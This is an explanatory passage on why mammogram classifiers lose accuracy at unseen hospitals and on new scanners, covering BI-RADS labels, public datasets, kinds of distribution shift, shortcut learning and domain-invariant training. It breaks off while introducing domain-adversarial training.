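# Separating disease features from dataset bias in mammogram classification

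## Mammograms, classifiers and data from unseen hospitals

A mammogram is a low-dose X-ray image of the breast. A mammogram classifier is a program that scores these images, usually for how likely they are to show cancer. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks trained on thousands of past images with known outcomes, and they often do worse at a hospital that supplied none of those images. Each image contains traces of the equipment and clinic that produced it, along with any signs of disease, and ordinary training does not distinguish between the two. Researchers are trying to separate them so that classifiers rely only on the signs of disease.

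### What the image contains

A standard exam produces four images, two of each breast. *MammoClean* (Zafari, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a review of public mammography datasets, describes the two views as craniocaudal (CC), taken from above, and mediolateral oblique (MLO), taken from the side at an angle. Both flatten a three-dimensional breast into a two-dimensional image, so normal tissue can overlap a tumour and hide it. To compensate, radiologists compare the two views of each breast, and the left breast with the right.

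Older mammograms are sheets of film, which researchers later scanned. Modern machines record the image digitally, and the manufacturer's software adjusts its contrast and brightness before the radiologist sees it. Each manufacturer does this differently. The raw image is tagged "for processing" and the adjusted one "for presentation", and many hospitals keep only the second. *VinDr-Mammo* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) contains 5,000 exams from two hospitals in Hanoi, with only the adjusted images because the hospitals had not stored the raw ones. Some newer machines also take a series of angled exposures (tomosynthesis), from which software reconstructs slices through the breast and a synthetic two-dimensional image.

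### What radiologists record

Radiologists in many countries report mammograms using the terms of BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System of the American College of Radiology (ACR). The ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) gives the current definitions. A mass is a three-dimensional finding that bulges outward along at least part of its edge. Its shape is oval, lobulated, round or irregular. Its margin is circumscribed if at least 75% of the edge is sharp, obscured if neighbouring tissue hides 25% or more of an otherwise sharp edge, indistinct if any part of the edge fades into its surroundings, and spiculated if lines radiate from it. Cysts and other benign masses tend to be oval or round with circumscribed margins, while cancers are more often irregular with indistinct or spiculated margins. Some classifiers are trained with clinical attributes as extra labels,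 mainly shape and margin.

Calcifications are specks of calcium that appear as bright dots on a mammogram. Radiologists judge them by their shape and their distribution in the breast, and many suspicious ones are under half a millimetre across. Breast density describes the whole breast and is separate from the density of a single mass. The scale runs from A (almost entirely fatty) to D (extremely dense). Breast density matters because dense tissue and tumours look about equally bright.

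The radiologist's report ends with an assessment category. Category 0 means the radiologist needs more images or earlier ones for comparison. Categories 1 (negative) and 2 (benign) carry essentially no likelihood of cancer. The likelihood is at most 2% for category 3 (probably benign), between 2% and 95% for category 4 (suspicious), and at least 95% for category 5. Category 6 is for cancers that a biopsy has already confirmed.

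The latest revision of these terms, ACR (2025), dropped "microlobulated" from the list of margins and brought back "lobulated" as a shape. *How Does ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Change the Radiologist’s Approach?* describes a 12-millimetre mass with a wavy outline. Under the 2013 terms, it is an oval mass with a microlobulated margin, and the margin makes it suspicious. Under the new terms, it is a lobulated mass with a circumscribed or indistinct margin, and it is suspicious because of its shape. Existing datasets mostly use the older terms, so a network trained on them learns a slightly different meaning of "margin" from the one radiologists now use.

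### Four tasks that share a name

"Mammogram classification" can mean four things. In the narrowest sense, somebody has already found a lesion, and the network classifies a small crop around it as benign or malignant. Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, tested a model of this kind called IAIA-BL. They used only biopsied masses, each cropped with a 100-pixel border. The network therefore didn't have to find the mass, and the data excluded masses that looked too harmless to biopsy.

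Deciding whether a whole image or exam shows cancer is harder because the network has to find the lesion as well as judge it. The network also usually works from a shrunken image. In *Revisiting Invariant Learning for Out-of-Domain Generalization on Multi-Site Mammogram Datasets*, Vo, Zare and colleagues (2025) reduced their mammograms to 576 by 448 pixels because of limited computing power. A digital original can measure 3,328 by 4,084 pixels, and fine calcifications may be lost when it is reduced that far.

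The correct label for a whole exam also depends on follow-up and on the rule for interpreting it. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) used exams from Emory University in Atlanta. It identified cancers from biopsy results within 180 days of a woman's first screening exam, and counted a woman as cancer-free if she had a negative screen within 500 days. Excluding women who met neither rule left 8,126 patients, 681 of them with cancer. In the Swedish dataset CSAW-CC, all earlier exams of a woman who later received a diagnosis carry the cancer label, and a separate field gives the time between exam and diagnosis. Some of those exams were taken more than two years before the diagnosis, so flagging them is closer to forecasting than to detection.

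Predicting the BI-RADS category means predicting a radiologist's opinion. In VinDr-Mammo, two radiologists read each exam independently and a third settled disagreements, but the dataset has no biopsy results. *Improving Normal/Abnormal and Benign/Malignant Classifications in Mammography with ROI-Stratified Deep Learning* nevertheless relabelled its categories 2 and 3 as benign and 4 and 5 as malignant. Category 4 starts at a 2% likelihood of cancer, so many of the images labelled malignant probably show benign lesions.

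Finally, predicting breast density does not involve detecting disease. The density pattern fills the whole breast, so shrinking the image does little harm. Almost every exam has a density label because radiologists record density routinely.

### How a network learns from pooled images

The ordinary way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimisation (ERM): choose the network's internal weights so that its average error on the training data is as small as possible. Write $x_i$ for an image, $y_i$ for its label (1 for cancer, 0 for none) and $f_\theta$ for the network with weights $\theta$. ERM looks for

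$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $\ell$ measures the error on one image. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. A network that gives a true cancer a probability of 0.9 pays about 0.1; one that gives it 0.1 pays about 2.3. Training software computes this error on a small batch of images, works out which way to nudge each weight to reduce it, makes the nudge and moves on to the next batch, many thousands of times.

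The $N$ images are pooled from all the training hospitals, so a hospital with ten times as many images as another has ten times the weight in the average error. The classifier can learn any cue that lowers this error, whether it comes from a tumour or a scanner.

Most networks consist of an encoder, which turns the millions of pixels in an image into perhaps a thousand numbers called features, and a much smaller classifier, which turns those features into a score. This split lets researchers train an encoder once on a huge collection of images and reuse it. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift*, Nguyen, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared 15 encoders, 12 of them ready-made and three that they had trained further on mammograms from Emory University. They kept the weights of all 15 fixed and trained only a linear classifier for each, which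 computes a weighted sum of the features.

### Seen and unseen hospitals

A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital, a screening centre, a whole dataset or a make of scanner. Researchers choose how to divide data into domains. Vo and colleagues treated each dataset as a domain, whereas *Domain generalization in deep learning-based mass detection in mammography* (2022) divided one British dataset into four domains by scanner manufacturer. A distribution shift is any difference between a classifier's training data and the data it is used on.

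An in-distribution test uses new patients from the training domains, while an out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses a domain that was absent from training. Vo and colleagues trained on five datasets from the United States, Portugal and Cyprus, held back some patients from the two American datasets for the in-distribution test, and used Egyptian and Swedish data for the OOD test. When an encoder is pretrained, its pretraining data also has to be checked for the test domain. Nguyen and colleagues left out one site of a public dataset because it overlapped with Emory's, and they warn that some of their encoders had been pretrained, without labels, on images from datasets later used for testing.

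Domain generalisation means training a classifier on several domains, such as hospitals, so that it works on an unseen one without using any data from it. In domain adaptation, the developer may use images from the new hospital, often without labels, to adjust the classifier. These images provide extra information, but someone has to collect them and repeat the adjustment at every new site. A classifier that generalises would work at a new site without these steps.

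### Scoring a classifier

Take six cases, three malignant and three benign, in order of the score that a classifier gave them.

| Case | Truth | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | malignant | 0.9 |
| 2 | malignant | 0.7 |
| 3 | benign | 0.6 |
| 4 | malignant | 0.4 |
| 5 | benign | 0.3 |
| 6 | benign | 0.1 |

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random malignant case gets a higher score than a random benign one. It is 0.5 on average for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. There are nine malignant–benign pairs here. Cases 1 and 2 score higher than all three benign cases, and case 4 scores higher than cases 5 and 6 but lower than case 3. Eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.89.

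A clinic also needs a threshold above which it calls a woman back. Sensitivity is the share of malignant cases above the threshold, and specificity is the share of benign cases below it. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier catches cases 1 and 2, misses case 4 and wrongly flags case 3, so sensitivity and specificity are both two thirds. For comparison, the VinDr-Mammo paper by Nguyen and colleagues quotes a recall rate of about 11%, a sensitivity of 86.9% and 5.1 cancers found per 1,000 screens for radiologists. These figures imply a specificity of roughly 89% and about twenty false alarms for every cancer found.

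Suppose a new scanner halves every score in the table. The order and the AUC stay the same, but no case reaches 0.5, so sensitivity drops to zero. A good AUC at a new hospital therefore doesn't guarantee that the old threshold still works there. Moffett and colleagues chose a threshold for IAIA-BL on data from Duke University, where its developers had trained it, and used the same threshold at the two outside sites.

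Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is a poor guide when cancer is rare, because a network can score highly by calling nearly every image healthy. One of the networks that Vo and colleagues trained reached an accuracy of 0.990 on the Swedish images, but its AUC was 0.495, which is no better than chance.

AUCs from different tasks are also not directly comparable. On the same 78 crops from Duke, IAIA-BL had an AUC of 0.95 for classifying the margin of a mass and 0.84 for predicting whether the mass was malignant. In the 2026 benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, the best average AUC on OOD datasets was 0.865 for density, 0.718 for cancer and 0.688 for BI-RADS category, and the encoder that did best on BI-RADS was not the best on the other two tasks. The calculation also differs, because the density and BI-RADS figures are averages over several categories, each compared with the rest. A strong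 OOD result on density is therefore weak evidence of performance on cancer, and a strong result on crops is weak evidence of performance on whole exams.

### The datasets that recur

Researchers reuse the same few datasets. One of the earliest is the Digital Database for Screening Mammography (DDSM), a collection of scanned film mammograms. Lee, Gimenez and colleagues cleaned up part of it to create CBIS-DDSM, which they describe in *A curated mammography data set for use in computer-aided detection and diagnosis* (2017). They removed 339 images in which a reviewer could not clearly see the supposed mass, and redrew the outlines of the masses in the rest.

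*The EMory BrEast imaging Dataset (EMBED)* (Jeong, Vey and colleagues, 2022) describes a far larger dataset, gathered from four hospitals, with roughly equal numbers of Black and White patients. *Emory Breast Imaging Dataset EMBED* (Isaac, 2025) reports a second version of EMBED with 260,815 patients, more than twice the original number.

*OPTIMAM Mammography Image Database* (Halling-Brown, Warren and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection from the British screening programme that keeps both raw and processed images and includes interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds. *Categorized contrast enhanced mammography dataset for diagnostic and artificial intelligence research* (Khaled, Helal and colleagues, 2022) presents CDD-CESM, which differs from the other datasets in that its patients received an injection of iodine contrast. Half of its images are subtractions that suppress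 normal tissue, and the other half look much like ordinary mammograms.

| Dataset | Country | Images | Labels | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDSM | United States | Scanned film, 2,620 exams | Pathology, BI-RADS, density, mass shape and margin | Lee and colleagues |
| CBIS-DDSM | United States | Scanned film, 891 mass and 753 calcification cases | As DDSM, with better outlines and ready-made crops | Lee and colleagues |
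| EMBED | United States | Digital, synthetic and tomosynthesis, 364,896 exams | Pathology, BI-RADS, density, mass shape and margin | Jeong and colleagues |
| VinDr-Mammo | Vietnam | Digital, 5,000 exams | BI-RADS and density from readers; no biopsies | Nguyen and colleagues |
| INbreast | Portugal | Digital, 115 cases | BI-RADS, density, lesion contours | Zafari and colleagues |
| OPTIMAM | United Kingdom | Digital, about 7 million images by 2025 | Normal, benign, screen-detected or interval cancer | Zafari and colleagues |
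| CSAW-CC | Sweden | Digital, 8,723 women in the shared subset | Cancer (873 women), time to diagnosis | Zafari and colleagues |
| CDD-CESM | Egypt | Contrast-enhanced, 2,006 images | Pathology or follow-up, BI-RADS, density, mass shape and margin | Khaled and colleagues |

The benign and malignant labels in INbreast are less reliable than they look. *Enhancing Breast Lesion Detection in Mammograms via Transfer Learning* reports 64 benign and 51 malignant cases, all with verified pathology. But Zafari and colleagues trace only 56 of the 115 cases to a biopsy, 45 of them malignant, and note that the public files omit the biopsy results.

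Switching datasets also changes several things at once. All of INbreast comes from one Siemens system in Porto, while the 69,697 EMBED exams in *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* all come from Hologic machines. A third of the images in CDD-CESM show a malignant finding, compared with about five cancers per 1,000 women in ordinary screening. Testing an EMBED-trained classifier on CDD-CESM therefore involves a different country, a different type of image and a much higher proportion of patients with cancer, and nobody can tell from the AUC alone which of these changes affected performance.

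## Why classifiers fail at new hospitals and on new scanners

To explain why a classifier performs worse at a new hospital, researchers have to distinguish between the changes that could have caused the drop. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) sort these changes into five kinds, according to which step between the patient and the labelled image differs between domains.

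### Five kinds of shift

Castro and colleagues write $Y$ for the label, $X$ for the image and $Z$ for the patient's true anatomy, which nobody observes directly. The subscript $D$ marks the domain. If the label is a biopsy result, the disease affects the anatomy, and the scanner then turns the anatomy into an image. The probability of a case is the product of three factors:

$$P_D(X,Y,Z) = P_D(Y)\;P_D(Z\mid Y)\;P_D(X\mid Z)$$

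Prevalence shift is a change in $P_D(Y)$, the proportion of cases with the disease. Manifestation shift is a change in $P_D(Z\mid Y)$, the form the disease takes in the body. Acquisition shift is a change in $P_D(X\mid Z)$, the way a given breast becomes an image.

If the label is a radiologist's opinion of the image, the image comes before the label and the factors are different:

$$P_D(X,Y,Z) = P_D(Z)\;P_D(X\mid Z)\;P_D(Y\mid X)$$

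Population shift is a change in $P_D(Z)$, the mix of patients. Annotation shift is a change in $P_D(Y\mid X)$, so two hospitals would label the same image differently. Acquisition shift can also occur.

Moffett and colleagues went through the five kinds for the masses from Duke, Emory and the software vendor iCAD on which they tested IAIA-BL. The data from the DREAM challenge, a public competition to build cancer detectors, provide more examples. *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* (Schaffter, Buist and colleagues, 2020) describes the challenge's two sets of exams, from Kaiser Permanente Washington in the United States and the Karolinska Institute in Sweden.

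| Shift | Example in mammography | Data described by |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Mean age of 58 in the American data and 53 in the Swedish data | Schaffter and colleagues |
| Prevalence | 46% of test images malignant at Duke, 26% at Emory, over 99% at iCAD | Moffett and colleagues |
| Acquisition | About 80% of Duke's test images from GE machines, all of Emory's from Hologic | Moffett and colleagues |
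| Manifestation | 27% of cancers in situ in the American data, 13% in the Swedish data | Schaffter and colleagues |
| Annotation | One radiologist labelled all the margins at Duke, several did so at Emory | Moffett and colleagues |

In-situ cancers are still confined to the milk ducts and usually appear as calcifications rather than masses. A classifier that is better at recognizing masses would therefore probably do better on the Swedish cancers, even if the scanners were identical.

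Hospitals usually differ in more than one of these ways. Emory's radiologists also drew looser boxes around lesions than Duke's, because they were marking areas for a clinical check rather than preparing data for a network. Any of the five shifts could have contributed to the drop in IAIA-BL's AUC for malignancy from 0.84 at Duke to 0.74 at Emory.

Many papers on domain generalisation use a coarser division. *Domain Generalization for Medical Image Analysis* (Yoon, Oh and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes covariate shift, in which $P(X)$ changes but $P(Y\mid X)$ does not, from concept shift, in which $P(Y\mid X)$ changes. This division puts a new scanner and an older group of patients in the same class, although they call for different remedies. Yoon and colleagues also point out that images vary within one hospital, as the hardware ages and staff change the software settings. *Physical imaging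 parameter variation drives domain shift* (Kilim, Olar and colleagues, 2022) lists the scanner's physical settings as a source of domain shift, alongside differences in tissue and in doctors' labelling.

### Why it matters that disease causes the image

To determine the direction of causation between image and label, Castro and colleagues ask whether editing the image before it was labelled would have changed the label. Editing a mammogram could change the radiologist's description of a margin, the density grade or the BI-RADS category, but not what a pathologist finds in the tissue. A classifier trained on biopsy results therefore predicts a cause (the disease) from its effect (the image), which Castro and colleagues call an anticausal task.

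In an anticausal task, a change in prevalence does limited damage. If nothing else changes, malignant cases look the way they did before, and so do benign ones. The AUC compares the scores of these two groups and doesn't depend on their sizes, so it stays the same. The predicted probabilities do become wrong, and Bayes' rule shows by how much:

$$\frac{P(\text{cancer}\mid x)}{P(\text{no cancer}\mid x)} = \frac{P(x\mid \text{cancer})}{P(x\mid \text{no cancer})}\times\frac{P(\text{cancer})}{P(\text{no cancer})}$$

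Suppose half the training cases were cancers and the classifier gives an image a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. In training, the odds of cancer before seeing the image were 1, so the whole factor of 9 comes from the image. In a screening programme with 5 cancers per 1,000 women, these odds are 0.005/0.995. Multiplying them by 9 gives odds of about 0.045, or a probability of 4.3%. Anyone who knows the new prevalence can make this correction without retraining the network. The correction doesn't change how the classifier ranks images, so a real drop in AUC at a new hospital must have another cause.

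The remaining shifts are harder to correct. Population shift is harmless in theory when the label depends on the image, provided the network is flexible enough and the training data cover the new kinds of patient. Correcting annotation shift may require relabeling images under a common rule. The 2025 revision of the BI-RADS terms creates such a shift between old datasets and new reports. Castro and colleagues see no general remedy for manifestation shift without strong assumptions about how the disease differs.

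To handle acquisition shift, developers can bring images to a common resolution and brightness, or train the encoder so that its features look alike across domains. Castro and colleagues warn that matching features this way can do harm when prevalence differs. In the test sets, 46% of images were malignant at Duke and 26% at Emory, so even an encoder that separated malignant from benign perfectly would produce different mixtures of features at the two hospitals. Forcing the mixtures to match would give some malignant cases the features of benign ones, or the reverse.

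The direction of causation also affects how useful unlabelled images are. If disease causes the image, many unlabelled mammograms together can show groupings that correspond to disease. But when the label is only a radiologist's reading of the image, additional images without readings should in theory provide no information about how radiologists read. Castro and colleagues knew of no systematic test of this prediction in medical imaging.

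Researchers can also create shifts when they choose which cases to include. Lee and colleagues dropped images in which a reviewer could not clearly see the mass, so CBIS-DDSM contains clearer masses than a clinic would encounter. The effect is worse when the choice depends on both the image and the diagnosis. If a hospital keeps every image of cancer, because cancers are scarce, but only its sharpest images of healthy women, blur will predict cancer in that dataset, although the two are unrelated in the clinic.

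### One task on three makes of scanner

A change of scanner manufacturer alone can make a density classifier fail. *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers* (Hickman, Gomes and colleagues, 2025) used processed mammograms from the OPTIMAM database of 10,156 women aged 47 to 73 with normal screening results. Commercial software called Volpara estimated the share of dense tissue in each woman's breasts. Hickman and colleagues labelled the breasts dense if this share was above 9.37%, the cut-off for the top quarter of the group.

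One study trained the same kind of network on three sets of images, one from Hologic machines, one from GE machines and one with equal numbers from Hologic, GE and Siemens. Each training set contained 2,169 women, so the amount of data cannot explain any difference between the classifiers. There were too few Siemens images for a Siemens-only training set, but enough for a test set of 395 women.

The Hologic classifier had an AUC of 0.98 on new Hologic images, 0.90 on Siemens images and 0.56 on GE images, which is barely better than chance. The GE classifier had an AUC of 0.97 on new GE images, but only 0.68 and 0.63 on the other two makes.

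The mixed classifier did about as well on Hologic images as the one trained only on Hologic. On GE images it did significantly worse than the GE classifier, even though a third of its training images came from GE machines. Hickman and colleagues suggest that a larger share of GE images might close this gap. Across all the test sets, they estimate a 96% probability that the mixed classifier is better than the GE classifier and a 75% probability that it is better than the Hologic one. The 75% figure is weak evidence, and the images came from only three makes of scanner.

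Hickman and colleagues trained five more Hologic classifiers, each on a different group of women, to see how much of this could be due to chance. The new classifiers' AUCs on the same Hologic test set ranged from 0.974 to 0.982, with a standard deviation of 0.003. The original Hologic classifier's drop in AUC on GE images is more than a hundred times that standard deviation.

Differences between the women are also unlikely to explain the failure. The women with Siemens images were older and had thinner, denser breasts than the other two groups, yet the Hologic classifier performed fairly well on their images. It failed on the GE images, even though the women in the GE and Hologic groups had similar average breast density and their average ages were within a few months of each other.

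The remaining possible explanation is differences between the machines. Hologic and Siemens use amorphous selenium detectors with 70-micrometre pixels, while GE uses a caesium iodide phosphor with 100-micrometre pixels. Each manufacturer also applies its own processing software. The good result on Siemens images suggests that the detector or pixel size may matter, but Hickman and colleagues could not separate their effects from those of the processing. They propose repeating the experiment on raw images to remove the effect of processing.

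All of this concerns breast density, not cancer. Density depends largely on how much of the breast looks bright, which processing software changes. A cancer classifier may depend more on the outline of a mass or the pattern of calcifications, so it may lose less accuracy when the scanner manufacturer changes.

### How a classifier can learn the hospital

In Hickman's experiment, the problem came from scanners missing from the training data. Differences between the training hospitals can also cause errors. If two hospitals supply 1,000 cases each and their scanners produce visibly different images, a network could ignore the breast and base its answer on how the scanner makes the image look.

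| | Malignant | Benign | Classifier's answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 800 | 200 | Always malignant | 800 |
| Hospital 2 | 200 | 800 | Always benign | 800 |

This classifier is right in 1,600 of 2,000 cases, an accuracy of 80%. In 64% of malignant–benign pairs (0.8 × 0.8), the malignant case comes from hospital 1 and the benign one from hospital 2, so the classifier ranks them correctly. In another 32%, both cases come from the same hospital and get the same score, which counts as half right. The AUC over the pooled cases is therefore 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. Within either hospital, every pair is tied, so the AUC is 0.5.

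Now a third hospital buys the same scanner as hospital 1, and 10% of its cases are malignant. The classifier labels every case malignant and is right 10% of the time.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. In Castro's terms, prevalence and acquisition both depend on the hospital, so an image's appearance is correlated with the disease. This correlation holds in the training data, so empirical risk minimization (ERM) does not penalize a classifier for using it.

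Real networks also learn signs of disease, which makes the shortcut harder to notice. Suppose 75% of malignant cases and 25% of benign ones have a spiculated margin at both hospitals. Seeing it multiplies the odds of cancer by 3, and not seeing it divides them by 3. Knowing the hospital multiplies or divides them by 4. If the network learns both cues perfectly, it gives four different scores.

| Image | Odds of cancer in the training data | Score |
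|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1, spiculated | 4 × 3 = 12 | 0.92 |
| Hospital 1, not spiculated | 4 ÷ 3 = 1.33 | 0.57 |
| Hospital 2, spiculated | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Hospital 2, not spiculated | 1 ÷ 12 = 0.08 | 0.08 |

These are the correct probabilities for the training data, and no other scores based on the two cues would give a lower average error. But at a threshold of 0.5, the margin never changes the answer, because every image from hospital 1 scores above the threshold and every image from hospital 2 scores below it. The AUC is 0.88 when the hospitals are pooled but 0.75 within each one.

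At the third hospital, the AUC is still 0.75 because the classifier ranks cases by margin. But it flags every woman, and it gives a spiculated mass a 0.92 probability of cancer when the true probability is 0.25. A classifier that used only the margin would be right 75% of the time at all three hospitals.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays and mammograms

Shortcuts became widely known through work on chest X-rays. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues, 2023) describes two well-known cases. In 2018 Zech and colleagues showed that pneumonia classifiers could identify the hospital system and department an image came from, and that they did not generalise to three outside sites. In 2021 DeGrave and colleagues examined COVID-19 classifiers whose positive and negative images came from entirely different datasets, and found that the classifiers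 were recognising the dataset. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) gives another example, chest drains in images of collapsed lungs. A drain is a treatment, so a classifier that relies on drains finds patients whom a doctor has already diagnosed.

Tsue and colleagues found much the same in mammography. They trained a cancer classifier on exams from Washington University in St. Louis and from OPTIMAM, a British collection. In the American test set, 0.9% of screening exams showed cancer, as in ordinary screening, compared with 31.4% in the British set, which is higher because OPTIMAM contains extra cancers.

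The result resembles the example with two cues. The classifier's AUC was 0.945 on the pooled screening exams, but 0.838 on the American exams alone and 0.892 on the British exams alone. Tsue and colleagues call this the AUC paradox. British exams got higher scores whether or not they showed cancer, and most of the cancers were British, so recognising the country raised the pooled AUC. A separate network trained to tell the two sources apart had an AUC of 0.954, so the images contained the information needed to identify the country.

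Tsue and colleagues then retrained the classifier on data in which each source contributed the same number of cancers and the same number of healthy exams. The pooled AUC fell to 0.920, but the AUC rose to 0.861 on the American exams and to 0.918 on the British ones. The shortcut had apparently hindered the classifier from learning to recognize cancer. The American gain is uncertain, because that test set contained only 102 cancers and the confidence intervals overlap widely.

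They also made a harsher comparison between two tests. One set British cancers against healthy American exams, where the shortcut helps, and the other set American cancers against healthy British exams, where it hurts. Balancing reduced the AUC gap between the tests from 0.367 to 0.092 but did not remove the shortcut. A simple classifier could still identify the source from the network's features, with an AUC of 0.692, down from 0.872.

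Exam type also worked as a shortcut. In St. Louis, diagnostic exams, which include follow-ups of suspicious findings, showed cancer about ten times as often as screening exams. The balanced classifier's AUC was 0.903 on the two types together and about 0.86 on each alone. Training only on screening exams raised the AUC for American screening from 0.861 to 0.882, even though it removed many cancers from the training data.

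Even the lettering on a mammogram can help a classifier predict cancer. Many mammograms carry a small marker that gives the side and view. Tsue and colleagues trained a network on images with the breast removed, leaving only the marker. The network predicted cancer with an AUC of 0.691 in St. Louis, where images without a marker were about twice as likely to show cancer, but only 0.542 on the British images. Tsue and colleagues had removed the markers before training their main classifier, so the AUC paradox came from something else in the images.

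Tsue and colleagues tested only on new patients from their two training sources. Their results show that shortcuts distort the scores of mammogram classifiers, but not how much those shortcuts reduce performance at an unseen hospital.

Shortcuts can also arise within one hospital system. Radiographers tape small metal markers to the skin, a circle over a mole and a triangle over a lump that someone can feel. In *Radio-opaque artefacts in digital mammography*, Schueppert, Glocker and Roschewitz (2024) labelled such objects in 22,012 EMBED images and trained a network to find them in the rest of the dataset. About two thirds of the images with a triangle had a finding of some kind, compared with a quarter of all images.

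A classifier trained to separate normal images from those with any finding, including benign ones, flagged nearly every image with a triangle, so its specificity on them was extremely low. Its AUC was 0.79 on those images and 0.86 overall. The triangle does carry real information at Emory, because it means somebody felt a lump. But a person places it before the exposure, and at a clinic that doesn't use triangles, the classifier would have nothing to replace it.

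Some failures on images with foreign objects have causes other than shortcuts. The same classifier's AUC fell further, to 0.72, on images with breast implants, and it also raised too many false alarms on them. But implants were slightly more common among normal images than among images with findings, so the classifier could not have learned from their frequency that they signal disease. More likely, it did poorly because implants hide tissue and few training images contained them.

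*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) examines three networks trained to classify masses in VinDr-Mammo. The networks divide each image into small patches, and the paper maps how much each patch affects the prediction. In some images, patches outside the breast had a strong influence. The paper shows only a handful of selected images and does not report how often this happens.

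### Cancer detectors at other hospitals

Cancer detectors have had mixed results when tested on outside data, and many new models are never tested this way. For example, the diffusion model in *MammoDiff* (Nasayreh, Osman and colleagues, 2026) was trained at a cancer centre in Jordan and has not been tested outside that centre.

The DREAM challenge was one of the largest tests of mammogram classifiers. In 2016 and 2017, 126 teams took part, and the organisers ran the teams' software behind a firewall so that nobody could look at the images. The American training and test sets together held 144,231 exams. The Swedish set of 166,578 exams was used only for testing.

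Schaffter and colleagues report that the best single detector, trained on American exams, had an AUC of 0.858 on the American test exams and a higher one, 0.903, on the Swedish exams. A weighted combination of the top detectors reached 0.895 on the American exams and 0.923 on the Swedish ones. The teams ranked in almost the same order in both countries.

Schaffter and colleagues think the Swedish exams were easier to classify. The Swedish women went longer between screens, which gives tumours more time to grow and become visible, and more of their cancers were invasive. A higher AUC at a new site can therefore reflect a manifestation shift that makes cancers easier to detect, and it doesn't prove that the classifier is unaffected by other shifts.

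The same combination did worse in Los Angeles. *External Validation of an Ensemble Model for Automated Mammography Interpretation* (Hsu, Hippe and colleagues, 2022) tested it without changes on 37,317 screening exams from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The combination's AUC was 0.85, and its 11 individual models had AUCs between 0.77 and 0.83. At a threshold that matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 83%, the combination's specificity was 70%, compared with 93% for the radiologists.

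The make of scanner doesn't explain this loss, because all the UCLA exams came from Hologic machines and Hsu and colleagues describe the equipment at the two earlier sites as similar. The UCLA patients were more varied than the American and Swedish women in the challenge, who were mostly White. About 40% of the UCLA exams with a recorded race or ethnicity came from women in other groups.

Performance also depended on medical history. Hsu and colleagues tested a version of the combination that also used the radiologist's decision. Overall it performed about as well as the radiologists, with an AUC of 0.935, but among women who had already had breast cancer, its sensitivity was 60%, against 85% for the radiologists alone. Surgery leaves scars that can look like tumours, and the public datasets behind most of the DREAM models usually include no women with previous breast cancer. These women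 accounted for only about 6% of the exams with a known history, so they are unlikely to explain the whole loss in performance.

Part of the drop in performance may also come from better labels. UCLA's data included a regional registry that recorded cancers diagnosed at other hospitals. A dataset without such a registry would label some women with these cancers as healthy, so the detector's failure to flag them would not count as an error.

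A Thai detector generalized better. In *Deep Learning-Based Breast Cancer Detection in Mammography* (2025), Chamveha, Chaiyungyuen and colleagues trained it on exams from Siriraj Hospital in Bangkok and tested it on three sets of cases. Several of the researchers, including the lead author, work for Perceptra, whose product they tested.

| Test set | Cases | Malignant or suspicious | Benign | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
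|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siriraj, ordinary test set | 9,421 | 16% | 69% | 0.894 | 93% | 58% |
| Siriraj, confirmed by biopsy or follow-up | 883 | 44% | 23% | 0.963 | 97% | 76% |
| Two other hospitals | 761 | 49% | 26% | 0.937 | 93% | 69% |

At the other hospitals, the detector's AUC was 0.026 lower and its specificity about 8 percentage points lower than on the Siriraj test set confirmed by biopsy or follow-up. That set is a fairer comparison than the ordinary Siriraj test set because its mix of cases is much closer to the mix at the other hospitals. The detector did better at the other hospitals than on the ordinary set, but 69% of the cases in the ordinary set had benign findings, compared with 26% at the other hospitals, and benign findings are harder to tell from cancer than normal breasts are.

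Some choices in development may have helped. Chamveha and colleagues erased everything outside the breast, including the view markers that Tsue's network used as a clue. They also left out images with implants or pacemakers, so the result provides little evidence about women who have them.

The overall AUC fell only slightly, but it fell more for a group made up of enlarged lymph nodes in the armpit and distorted tissue without a visible mass. For this group, the AUC was 0.894 in the confirmed Siriraj cases and 0.786 at the other hospitals. The AUC fell from 0.963 to 0.927 for masses and from 0.968 to 0.948 for calcifications.

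## Training penalties that favour features common to all hospitals

To discourage shortcuts such as the look of a scanner, researchers add a penalty that grows when some chosen quantity differs between hospitals. Write $\Phi$ for the encoder, $w$ for the classifier on top of it, and $R^e(w\circ\Phi)$ for the average error on images from training hospital $e$, also called the risk. Training then looks for

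$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\;+\;\lambda\cdot\text{penalty}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. At $\lambda=0$ the training objective is the same as ERM, except that every hospital has equal weight regardless of how many images it supplied. The methods differ mainly in which quantity they hold equal across hospitals.

### Making the hospitals indistinguishable

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, put two classifiers on top of one encoder. One predicts the label, here cancer. The other, the domain classifier, predicts which domain the image came from. At each training step, both classifiers change their weights to reduce their own errors. The encoder changes its weights to reduce the error on cancer and to increase the error of the domain classifier. With $d$ for the domain classifier and $L_{\text{dom}}$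 for its error, the objective of this domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) is

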